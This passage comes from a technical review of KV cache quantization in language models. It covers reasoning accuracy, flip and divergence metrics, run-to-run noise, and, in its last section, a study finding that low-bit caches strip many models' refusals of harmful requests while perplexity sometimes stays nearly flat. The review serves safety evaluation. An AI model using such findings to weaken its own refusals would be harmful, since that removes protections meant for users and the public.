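MATH-500 has far more problems, so its results are more reliable. KVarN lost 3.4 points on it, so it is not lossless on this model, and it beat plain rotation (QuaRot) by only 0.3 points. The evidence for the second scaling step is much stronger on the other reasoning model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which scored 84.9% on MATH-500 with the baseline, 84.8% with KVarN, 77.0% with QuaRot and 74.4% with KIVI.

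Muller and colleagues tested their own method against versions of rival methods that differ from the originals. They ran KIVI with groups of 128 numbers, while its developers used groups of 32, which take more memory. Their version of KVQuant keeps 1% of the channels in 16 bits, whereas the original picks out individual extreme numbers. KVQuant's low score may reflect this version as much as the method Hooper and colleagues designed. The TurboQuant results come from vLLM's 3-bit version, which leaves four layers unquantized.

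TurboQuant scored higher than KIVI on a retrieval test but lower on AIME24. In the retrieval test, Qwen3-4B had to find a random ten-character code in a list of numbered lines. With 600 lines, it scored 90% with the baseline, 85% with TurboQuant and 74% with KIVI, and TurboQuant led KIVI at every list length. On AIME24, KIVI scored 6.6 points higher than TurboQuant. That gap is within KIVI's spread, but KIVI also led by 5.6 points on Phi-4. A team choosing between the two by retrieval alone might therefore have picked the cache that was worse for reasoning.

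### Longer answers as a symptom

Qwen3-4B's AIME24 answers were 19% longer with KVQuant than with the baseline. A model that makes a mistake may write more because it notices the mistake and starts again, or because it repeats itself without making progress. The test cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, and KVQuant's answers averaged 14,794, so many probably reached the limit. Since an answer cut off before its result counts as wrong, some of the lost accuracy may come from the limit. With a higher limit, the loss in accuracy might have been smaller and the increase in length larger.

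*WUSH-KV* reports how often this happens when Qwen3-8B works on LiveCodeBench programming problems, with a limit of 92,160 output tokens per problem. The paper compares its own 2-bit cache with OSCAR, another 2-bit method.

| Cache | Score | Tokens per answer | Answers cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.8% | 45,700 | 11% |
| *WUSH-KV*, 2-bit | 35.2% | 53,900 | 26% |
| OSCAR, 2-bit | 20.4% | 73,800 | 71% |

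Most of OSCAR's failures were answers that never finished. A simple 2-bit cache with a Hadamard rotation did even worse. With it, Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached the length limit on every AIME25 problem and solved none.

Testers can measure answer length without knowing the correct answers, so a company could monitor it in ordinary use. It can also reveal a change that has little effect on accuracy. On the programming test HumanEval, KVQuant made Qwen3-4B's answers 66% longer, while the score fell only from 88.8% to 85.2%. But answers of normal length can still be worse. TurboQuant lowered the same model's MATH-500 score by 5.6 points while making its answers only 2% longer.

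Longer answers also offset some of the savings. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* warns that they can increase the total time a user waits, even if each token takes less memory. Compression methods other than rounding can lengthen answers too. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) tested R-KV, which deletes tokens from the cache. At a 25% compression rate, MATH-500 answers became 39% longer with one model and 79% longer with another.

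### 4-bit NVFP4 caches

Many of the 2-bit formats above exist mainly in research code. NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, is closer to everyday use because recent NVIDIA GPUs can compute with it directly. Each number has a sign and one of eight magnitudes from 0 to 6, and every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale in the E4M3 format. With the scale included, each number takes 4.5 bits, 44% less than in an FP8 cache.

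NVFP4 is sensitive to outliers because all the numbers in a block share one scale. If the largest number is 12.0, the scale is 2 and the smallest positive value the block can store is 1, so 0.2 is rounded to 0 and 0.9 is rounded to 1.

*CarrierKV* (2026) traces much of the damage to a component that all keys share. Before RoPE rotates it, each key in a head is the sum of a constant vector and a remainder that depends on the content. In the four models the study tested, the constant part made up 61% to 73% of the keys' total squared length. It therefore sets the scale of most blocks, leaving only a few quantization levels to represent the content. The study estimates that this loses nearly one bit of precision.

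Subtracting the same vector from every stored key would not change attention, but RoPE rotates c by a different amount at each position, so no single vector can remove all of it afterwards. *CarrierKV* subtracts c before the rotation and stores only the remainder. With R(s) for the rotation at position s, the score is proportional to

q · R(s)k = q · R(s)r + q · R(s)c

The system computes the first term from the cache and the second from the position alone.

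The study measured perplexity on books in windows of 32,000 tokens and reported the increase over a 16-bit cache for each stretch of 4,000 tokens. On Qwen3-4B, NVFP4 keys raised perplexity by 0.80 in the first stretch and 1.07 in the last. FP8 keys raised it by 0.10 in the first and 0.27 in the last, while the increase with *CarrierKV* stayed between 0.17 and 0.24. An average over the whole window would not show this growth. The growth is consistent with accumulating errors, but a fuller cache could also cause it.

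For the reasoning tests, Qwen3-8B generated up to 32,000 tokens from short prompts, so most of the cache came from tokens it had generated. The first two rows average eight runs, and the next two average three runs.

| Test | 16-bit cache | NVFP4 | *CarrierKV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 and AIME25 | 65.2 ± 4.3% | 58.5 ± 3.3% | 60.8 ± 3.2% |
| HMMT25 (competition mathematics) | 37.1 ± 5.5% | 32.1 ± 6.7% | 32.9 ± 4.5% |
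| LiveCodeBench | 42.7 ± 1.5% | 41.5 ± 0.4% | 43.0 ± 1.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.9 ± 5.1% | 51.3 ± 1.6% | 52.9 ± 3.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 74.9% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 54.6% | 51.1% | 52.6% |

NVFP4 scored lower on all five tests, by 3.5 points on average. With eight runs, the 6.7-point loss on AIME is hard to attribute to chance, while the losses on LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond are within the usual variation. *CarrierKV* recovered less than half of the average loss, although it had removed most of the increase in perplexity. On Qwen3-8B, NVFP4 raised perplexity by 0.50 over the full 32,000 tokens, and *CarrierKV* raised it by 0.09.

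The experiments simulated a small accelerator chip, so the model's weights and activations were also in 4 bits. The quantized caches differed from one another only in their keys.

### NVIDIA's figure of under 1%

NVIDIA's *Optimizing Inference for Long Context and Large Batch Sizes*, which introduced the NVFP4 cache, reported a much smaller accuracy loss, less than 1% relative to BF16 and FP8. NVIDIA tested the cache on LiveCodeBench, MMLU-PRO (multiple-choice knowledge questions), MBPP (short Python programs) and RULER with 64,000 tokens.

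RULER answers and MBPP programs are short, so errors have little time to accumulate as the model writes. LiveCodeBench can require long reasoning, and NVIDIA cites near parity on it as evidence that quantization preserves multi-step work. *CarrierKV* measured its smallest loss from NVFP4 on the same test, at 1.2 points, so the two results are compatible. NVIDIA might have found a larger loss on a competition mathematics test.

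The choice of model matters at least as much. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, 2026) tested vLLM's NVFP4 cache on MATH-500 with three models.

| Model | BF16 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| Phi-4 | 75.3% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2% | 0.0% |

The differences for the first two models are within the noise. Three identical BF16 runs of the Llama model scored between 67.0% and 68.4%, but any two disagreed on about 47 of the 500 problems. Zhang concludes that a difference of up to 3 points between single runs is no evidence either way.

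Qwen2.5 failed for a reason other than accumulated errors. The step that computes its keys adds a large constant, which takes up most of the range in the model's first layer. The model also failed with an FP8 cache, scoring 1.6%. The problem was immediately visible in perplexity, which rose from 6.27 to 1,542 with NVFP4. Zhang restored the score to 72.0% with a 4-bit cache that subtracts the average key, rotates the keys, and keeps the first layer and the first four tokens in BF16.

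Other teams have kept losses small by adapting the cache or the model. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) reports that an NVFP4 cache scored within 0.5 points of BF16 on average across tests including AIME and LiveCodeBench. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a model with an NVFP4 cache retained a median of 99.36% of its reference accuracy over 35 benchmarks, compared with 99.52% with an FP8 cache. These medians do not rule out large losses on a few benchmarks. The model also had 4-bit weights and extra training to compensate for the rounding.

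NVIDIA's researchers later reported much worse results for plain NVFP4 in *NVFP4-MLA* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They tested DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K3, two large models that, like DeepSeek V3, cache one compressed vector per token. They note that earlier cache studies had mostly used perplexity, short answers or retrieval, and had not tested long reasoning. The table compares BF16 with plain NVFP4 and with "Corrected", their version that stores a second 4-bit number for the rounding error in each of the 64 most sensitive of the 576 channels.

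| Model and test | BF16 | Plain NVFP4 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME25 | 87.1% | 73.8% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, LiveCodeBench | 71.3% | 62.1% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, RULER | 93.0% | 90.5% | 92.8% |
| Kimi-K3, AIME25 | 96.2% | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| Kimi-K3, LiveCodeBench | 57.5% | 10.7% | 57.3% |
| Kimi-K3, RULER | 97.0% | 96.0% | 97.1% |

Ni and colleagues also rounded the queries and attention weights and did the arithmetic in 4 bits, whereas NVIDIA's original version first converted the cache to FP8, so these losses do not come from storage alone. Still, the AIME25 scores average 64 attempts per problem, so DeepSeek-R1's 13-point drop is well established. Kimi-K3's RULER score fell by one point under the same settings that left it unable to solve most of the programming problems it had solved before.

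## Counting changed token choices in 802 altered copies of 19 models

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed counting changed answers, because an unchanged accuracy score can hide them. They called a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right a "flip". Other researchers have since counted flips in single tokens, which makes it possible to measure how many choices change for a given shift in the model's probabilities.

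A model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If 8 of those answers become wrong and 8 of the other 30 become right, accuracy stays at 70%, but 16% of the answers have flipped.

Dutta and colleagues tested six ways of quantizing a model's weights. Some of these methods also round activations. On seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, 12–30% of answers flipped in the 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

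Gains and losses nearly balance because wrong answers change more easily than right ones, even though a right answer can go wrong in several ways and a wrong one can be corrected in only one. Small errors mostly change answers with a small margin, which is the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, Llama-2-70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version changed 13.2% of the model's wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones.

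Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. If rounding raises some tokens' log-probabilities and lowers others by the same total amount, perplexity stays the same, however large the individual changes are.

### KL divergence and total variation

Two other measures compare all the probabilities at a position, not only the top choice. With p(v) for the baseline's probability of token v and q(v) for the altered model's,

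KL = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

TV = ½ Σ_v |p(v) − q(v)|

Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Testers usually average both over all positions in a text.

For example, suppose rounding changes the probabilities of three tokens from (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.46, 0.49, 0.05). Total variation is ½ × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. KL is 0.50 × log(0.50/0.46) + 0.45 × log(0.45/0.49), or about 0.003. The second token is now the most probable, so the choice changes from the first token to the second.

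A change to (0.54, 0.41, 0.05) gives the same total variation and almost the same KL, but the first token is still the most likely. So neither measure can show whether a particular choice changed. They can only predict how many choices change over a long text.

### The 802 copies

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured that relationship on 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The 802 altered copies came from nine kinds of change: KV cache quantization, three methods of weight quantization, three methods of pruning (setting some weights to zero), removal of whole layers, and random noise in the weights.

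The texts included GSM8K problems, MMLU questions and Wikipedia articles. In most cases the original model first wrote an answer, always picking its most probable token. The original and the altered copy then read that answer, and at each position Felicio recorded KL, total variation and whether the top token differed, which counts as a flip. A flip doesn't affect later positions, because both models read the same fixed text (teacher forcing).

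The share of flipped positions was close to the total variation. The ratio of the flipped share to total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. If total variation averages 0.02, about 2% of token choices can be expected to change.

### Why flips follow the square root of KL

KL is less directly related to flips. If rounding shifts the logits by a small amount ε, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to ε. The number of positions with a gap small enough for this change to close also grows roughly in proportion to ε, but KL grows with ε². In the example above, half the shift gives (0.48, 0.47, 0.05), which halves the total variation to 0.02 and reduces KL by three quarters, to 0.0008.

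Flips should therefore grow with the square root of KL, so cutting KL to a quarter only halves the number of flips. Felicio found average exponents between 0.48 and 0.53 on the different texts, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root. The rule worked up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, above which flips rose faster than it predicts.

For a given model and text, all nine kinds of change followed nearly the same curve relating flips to √KL. Across models and texts, the number of flips at the same √KL varied by a factor of four, mostly because testers average KL over the tokens before taking the square root.

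Suppose two texts of 100 tokens both have an average KL of 0.01. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the average of the square roots is 0.1. In the second, four tokens have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the average of the square roots is 0.02. The first text should have about five times as many flips. GSM8K solutions resemble the second text, because the model assigns most tokens a probability near 1 and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. The divergence is more evenly spread in Wikipedia articles.

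Felicio then compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence.

| Copies compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Either measure works for comparing several cache formats on one model and one text. Comparing KL figures from two papers that used different models and texts is less reliable, because about one pair in nine would be in the wrong order.

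Felicio also wrote down predictions before testing models on new texts, which were Python programs. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested, while three predictions about KL each failed for at least half of them. A further test used three new models, some running real low-precision GPU code. The ratio stayed in the expected range for 37 of 38 quantized versions, but one model's median ratio on code was 0.91 across all its versions, so total variation overstated its number of flips by about 10%.

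Total variation has a practical use in speculative decoding, where a smaller or compressed model can propose tokens for another model to accept or reject. In vLLM, it predicted the share of accepted tokens with an average error of 1.1–2.4%. With KL divergence, the error was 2.5–5.1% on GSM8K and about 18–22% on code.

### How large a change a flip requires

The ratio of about one is an observation, but there is also an exact limit. If δ is the baseline's margin at a position, the top token can change only if

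TV ≥ δ / 2

For a new token to overtake the old top token, the probability the old one loses plus the probability the new one gains must at least equal the margin between them. Neither change can be larger than the total variation, so a flip needs a total variation of at least half the margin. In the example the margin is 0.05, so the minimum is 0.025. The full shift of 0.04 is enough, but half of it, 0.02, is not. With top probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the total variation would have to reach 0.425.

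For a whole text, let F(h) be the share of positions with a margin below h. Then for any h above zero,

flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2 TV / h

This limit is loose. If total variation averages 0.01 and 5% of positions have a margin below 0.2, the limit allows up to 15% of choices to flip, but the measured ratio predicts about 1%. In the altered copies, the share of choices that flipped was a median of 16% of the limit.

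The actual number depends on which positions the errors affect. Felicio calculated how purely random noise in the logits would change the original models' probabilities, and the result matched the observed ratio of flips to total variation with a median error of about 3%. Compression evidently disturbs token choices much as random noise does. A method with more systematic errors might not follow the same rule, and removing whole layers departed from it slightly.

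### What the study covers about caches

Quantized caches made up 110 of the 802 copies. Their KL was mostly low, while pruned models were mostly above 0.1 nats. The caches had about 1.4% fewer flips than expected from a curve fitted to the other eight kinds of change. In the range where all nine kinds overlapped, from 0.03 to 0.20 nats, the difference was 1.6%. At the same KL, rounding the cache therefore changes about as many token choices as rounding or pruning the weights.

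Small divergences are hard to measure accurately. The models' BF16 logits are rounded to steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats, so the top two tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.2% of positions when the models wrote their answers. At the lowest divergences, most flips came from these ties. Felicio recalculated the logits in FP32 for 42 of the 54 combinations of model and text.

The software can also miscalculate KL. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares generation from a cache with a full recalculation of the text. PyTorch's standard function was off by more than 600% in FP32 and FP16 and by 19% in BF16. Calculating KL directly from the logits kept the error below 0.05%.

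Felicio simulated the compression in most of the experiments, including all the main ones, so a fault like the one in Hopper's FP8 sums would not have appeared in them. FP8 went effectively untested because 10 of 12 FP8 runs in the test with real GPU code produced infinite or undefined logits, and Felicio excluded them. Felicio tested 2-bit caches only in a side check on four models and left the results out of all the fits. None of the texts tested retrieval from long documents.

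The totals for caches also combine keys and values, which can have very different effects. *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache* (2026) describes a test that added random noise to the cache of Qwen2.5-1.5B after the model had read 255 tokens. At one noise level, the model kept its top token in 99.2% of cases when the noise was in the values, but in 61.7% when it was in the keys. The gap may be smaller in other models, since keys in the Qwen2.5 family can be unusually hard to quantize.

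### What a changed token costs

Felicio stresses that none of these measures shows how much harm a change does. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same flip rate. The copy pruned by removing the smallest weights lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the copy pruned with a method called Wanda gained 4.8 points.

A very low KL may still be reassuring about average accuracy. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that added increasing amounts of noise to six models. Accuracy stayed at the baseline while KL was below 0.01, then fell roughly in a straight line as KL rose. The experiment varied the amount of one kind of disturbance, whereas Felicio's example compares two kinds at a KL ten times higher.

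Testers can separate harmful changes from helpful ones if they know the correct answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, did this for two models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the possible purposes of a customer's message. They quantized the weights but not the cache. With one 4-bit format, the larger model (27 billion parameters) changed 1,000 of its 31,275 decisions. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another, for a net loss of six correct answers.

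Counting changes by direction also works for other decisions, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request. A paired significance test can check whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain.

### An unquantized model can disagree with itself

Some flips would occur without quantization, because the order in which numbers are added can change the result, as in Hopper's FP8 sums. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in BF16. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 gives about 1.0078 if the two small numbers come first, but exactly 1 if one of them comes last.

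GPU programs may split up their sums differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests they process together. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), considers this the main reason that public AI services give inconsistent answers, since the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

When two tokens are almost equally likely, these tiny differences can change which one the model outputs. In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

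The table lists differences that researchers measured between unquantized runs. The second and third rows show results for the two models that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested.

| Source | What changed | Results that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Felicio | GPU kernel | about 0.2% of token choices |
| Blagojevich and Sunderland | Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 0.33% and 0.62% of decisions |
| Blagojevich and Sunderland | GPU kernel | 0.42% and 0.58% of decisions |

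Larger effects are possible. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that raising the batch size from 1 to 8 changed up to 6 of Qwen3-4B's 225 multiple-choice answers (2.7%). The number of correct answers changed by at most three, so the paper treats differences of up to three as noise.

Small numerical differences affect long answers more. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME24 with two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. Although the model always picked its most probable token, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points over the 12 settings, or almost three of the 30 problems. On MATH-500, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. When they did the calculations in FP32, the variation on AIME24 disappeared.

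Reusing a cache can have a similar effect even if it stays in 16 bits. Many servers keep the keys and values from the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* compares reusing them with recalculating them, in tasks where Qwen2.5-7B used software tools over about ten requests. The two methods led to different outputs in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Without reuse, repeated runs matched exactly.

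Lu and Ni (2026) measured the noise as a KL divergence in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* They changed the order of the sums in an unquantized Qwen3-8B and found a KL of 0.17–0.22 nats per 768-token sequence, or an average of 0.0002–0.0003 nats per token. That would correspond to flips at about 0.2–1% of positions under Felicio's square-root rule, though the rule was tested only at somewhat higher divergences.

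### Choosing the right baseline run

A flip count for a quantized cache therefore needs to be compared with the number of flips between two baseline runs. Repeating the same run may give zero flips and understate the noise. If the quantized version uses a different kernel or batch size, the second baseline run should use that kernel or batch size too, with the cache still in 16 bits.

The serving program should also stay the same. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports GSM8K scores for unquantized models in four programs. Llama-3.1-8B's scores differed by only 0.22 points, but those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed by 4.55. Someone who compares a quantized cache in one program with a baseline in another could mistake a gap like that for damage from quantization.

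One extra run may not be enough to show how much a model's decisions vary between identical runs. Blagojevich and Sunderland started a server with the same 4-bit model three times. Two of the starts differed from each other on 4 of 2,400 decisions, and each differed from the third on 22. Quantization flipped far more decisions, and the number was much steadier, at 137 to 139 for each start.

vLLM has a mode that removes this kind of noise by always adding numbers in the same order, but in Lu and Ni's test it ran at 55% of the normal speed.

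### Keeping the answers that a compressed cache loses

In *KVDiagnosis*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the prompt-by-prompt approach to caches. They ran Qwen3-8B on 2,600 prompts with a full cache, then with eight kinds of cache compression, and kept every case in which a correct answer became wrong. One of the eight was HQQ quantization at 8, 4 and 2 bits, with up to 128 recent tokens left unrounded.

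"Lost" in the table means the share of the baseline's correct answers that became wrong. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several documents.

| Cache | RULER, 8k tokens | Lost | RULER, 16k tokens | Lost | HotpotQA | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.1 | – | 96.8 | – | 74.0 | – |
| 8-bit | 97.0 | 0.9% | 96.9 | 0.4% | 72.5 | 2.0% |
| 4-bit | 97.1 | 2.8% | 96.0 | 2.9% | 70.0 | 5.4% |
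| 2-bit | 20.0 | 84.8% | 9.2 | 92.8% | 21.0 | 72.3% |

With a 4-bit cache, the model got exactly the same score as the baseline on the shorter RULER prompts but lost 27 of the baseline's 968 correct answers. Some of these losses may be small, because RULER gives partial credit and Qiu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was complete. The baseline scored 97.1 but got 88.0% of the prompts completely right. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, the score also stayed the same at 4 bits, but the model lost three of 59 correct answers.

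For each lost answer, Qiu and colleagues measured KL while both versions processed the reference answer. Across all eight kinds of compression, KL distinguished lost answers well from those that stayed correct. But it averaged only 0.003 for the 27 answers lost with the 4-bit cache, and it rounded to zero for the nine lost with the 8-bit cache. With the 2-bit cache, it averaged 2.4.

In these cases, two tokens may have been nearly tied, or the model may have started its own answer with different words and reached a position that the reference does not contain.

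The 8-bit losses on RULER (0.4% and 0.9%) are also about as frequent as the differences between unquantized runs in the table above. Qiu and colleagues ran the full cache only once per prompt, so we can't tell from their results how many of these answers changed because of rounding and how many would have changed anyway. One way to find out would be to run the same code as for the quantized cache, but with unrounded 16-bit numbers stored in the cache.

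## Refusals lost under low-bit caches in eleven models

Refusals have no reference answer like those Qiu and colleagues used, but testers can check whether a model that declines a harmful request with a 16-bit cache also declines it with a lower-bit one. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) reports this test for eleven models. With a 4-bit cache, one model lost 90% of its refusals, and another lost 15% while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The paper also proposes a cause and several repairs, but its tables support some of these claims much better than others.

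### How the study counted refusals

The models have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and their makers trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The 1,894 prompts come from five sets.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful requests |
| HarmBench | 320 | More varied harmful requests |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 harmless questions that sound harmful, 200 harmful ones |
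| IFEval | 541 | Instructions whose format a program can check |
| Custom set | 63 | 19 harmful requests, 21 for private data, 23 attempts to trick the model |

The main measure is the share of baseline refusals that turn into compliance:

refusals lost = (requests refused at 16 bits but answered at b bits) / (requests refused at 16 bits)

Mistral-7B, for example, refused 328 AdvBench requests with a 16-bit cache. With a 4-bit cache, it answered 50 of these, so it lost 15.2% of its refusals. The measure does not count requests that changed from an answer to a refusal.

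Xu and colleagues simulated the quantization. Their code rounded each layer's keys and values as the model computed them, converted them back to 16 bits and passed them to attention. In the main tests, each token had one scale and one zero point per layer for its keys, and another pair for its values. The rounding also applied during prefill, so it could change the first token of an answer, which KIVI's rounding cannot do. The models always picked the most probable token and wrote at most 256 tokens.

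Another language model, WildGuard, labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance. To check the labels, two people labelled 200 answers without knowing which model or cache had produced them. They agreed on 95% of the answers, and WildGuard's labels matched their final labels on 94%.

### Refusals lost and gained

The table shows results on AdvBench. The perplexity columns give multiples of each model's 16-bit perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

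| Model | Perplexity, 4-bit | Refusals lost, 4-bit | Perplexity, 3-bit | Refusals lost, 3-bit | Refusals lost, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6,900× | 90.3% | 10,700× | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.03× | 15.2% | 1.35× | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.10× | 10.6% | 2.58× | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.03× | 5.4% | 1.26× | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.19× | 4.8% | 4.95× | 43.7% | 98.0% |
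| DeepSeek-7B | 1.09× | 3.7% | 9.06× | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.03× | 1.8% | 2.40× | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12× | 0.8% | 4.81× | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.02× | 0.2% | 1.52× | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 1.10× | 0.2% | 3.63× | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.02× | 0.0% | 1.20× | 1.2% | 50.0% |

Most of the models have a bit width below which refusals disappear quickly, and this threshold differs widely between models. Gemma-2-9B kept almost all its refusals at 3 bits and lost nearly all of them at 2, while Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals had already collapsed at 4 bits. A bit width that preserves refusals in one model may therefore not preserve them in another of similar size.

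The paper also gives total refusal rates, from which one can calculate how many refusals each model gained.

| Model and cache | Refused at 16 bits | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 328 | 50 | 44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4-bit | 378 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 484 | 8 | 25 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 478 | 96 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 488 | 252 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 515 | 465 | 2 |

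Mistral-7B's total refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, with 50 refusals lost and 44 gained. If each changed request were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time. On HarmBench the model lost 23 refusals and gained 16. The 4-bit cache clearly changed many of its responses, but there is little evidence that it made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests overall. For DeepSeek-7B, Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, almost all the changes went in one direction.

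Some of Mistral-7B's changes might have occurred without quantization. It answered more than a third of the AdvBench requests even at 16 bits, so it was probably close to undecided on many of them. The paper has no second 16-bit run on AdvBench. Xu and colleagues repeated some tests with three random seeds and got identical results, but a model that always picks the most probable token doesn't use the seed. On IFEval, Qwen-2.5-7B passed 69.5% of the prompts in one 16-bit run and 64.0% in another run in a separate session.

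### What perplexity caught and missed

In Xu and colleagues' table, every model lost at least half its refusals at 2 bits, and perplexity was between 10 and 14,000 times the baseline. At 3 bits, perplexity was nine times the baseline for DeepSeek-7B and five times for Phi-3.5-mini. These results don't support their claim that perplexity stays near its baseline in most models whose refusals have already collapsed.

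Qwen-2.5-7B showed a warning sign even earlier, at 6 bits. The paper's text gives its perplexity there as "1,803×" the baseline, but 1,803 is the perplexity itself. The baseline is 6.52, so perplexity rose about 277-fold, which any engineer would notice.

The claim does hold for Mistral-7B at 4 bits, where perplexity rose by only 3% even though 94 of 520 decisions changed. Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a stronger example of lost refusals, with 96 lost and 6 gained, but its perplexity rose by 26%, enough to make most engineers look more closely. At 4 bits, its perplexity rose by only 3%, and it lost 26 refusals and gained 8 on AdvBench but lost 16 and gained 26 on HarmBench. None of the models whose perplexity stayed within about 3% of the baseline shows a clear overall loss of refusals on both sets of harmful requests.

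Perplexity correctly indicated a problem with Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, even though the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Its perplexity was almost five times the baseline, and XSTest showed that it had begun to refuse harmless questions, such as ones that merely contain a violent-sounding word. The table gives the share of harmless questions refused and the share of baseline refusals lost on the harmful ones.

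| Model | Harmless refused, 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Harmful: refusals lost, 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 7.2% | 30.4% | 85.2% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 16.8% | 58.0% | 82.4% | 5.9% | 30.6% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2% | 6.8% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 4.1% | 12.8% | 68.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.4% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 48.4% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 82.7% |
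| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 98.8% | 60.4% | 59.9% | 35.7% |

At 2 bits, every model refused far more harmless questions while answering many harmful ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models had lost the ability to tell the two apart, rather than becoming more permissive. On a test of only harmful requests, the 3-bit Llama would have appeared slightly safer than the original.

Instruction following can degrade before refusals do. Xu and colleagues ran IFEval, a test of instruction following, on only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. With an 8-bit cache, the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement fell from 69.5% to 59.9%, and it failed 23% of the prompts it had passed before. With the same cache, it lost only one of its 515 AdvBench refusals. Its IFEval pass rate was 16.8% at 6 bits and almost the same at 4 bits.

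The paper tests one other possible warning sign, the acceptance rate in speculative decoding, with Qwen-2.5-7B checking the tokens of a smaller Qwen model. Acceptance fell from 38.8% to 23.5% with a 4-bit cache for the larger model and rose to 43.4% with a 3-bit cache. Refusals fell to zero in both cases. Someone who knew the usual rate would have noticed the drop at 4 bits but probably not the rise at 3 bits.

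### Harmful answers or broken text

A model with a perplexity of 45,000 may be unable to explain anything, even though "compliance" suggests that it explained how to do something harmful. In *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (Swain, Han and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B with a similarly simple 4-bit cache scored 51% on a multiple-choice test with two options per question, and 30% and 24% on two tests with four options. All three scores are close to guessing.

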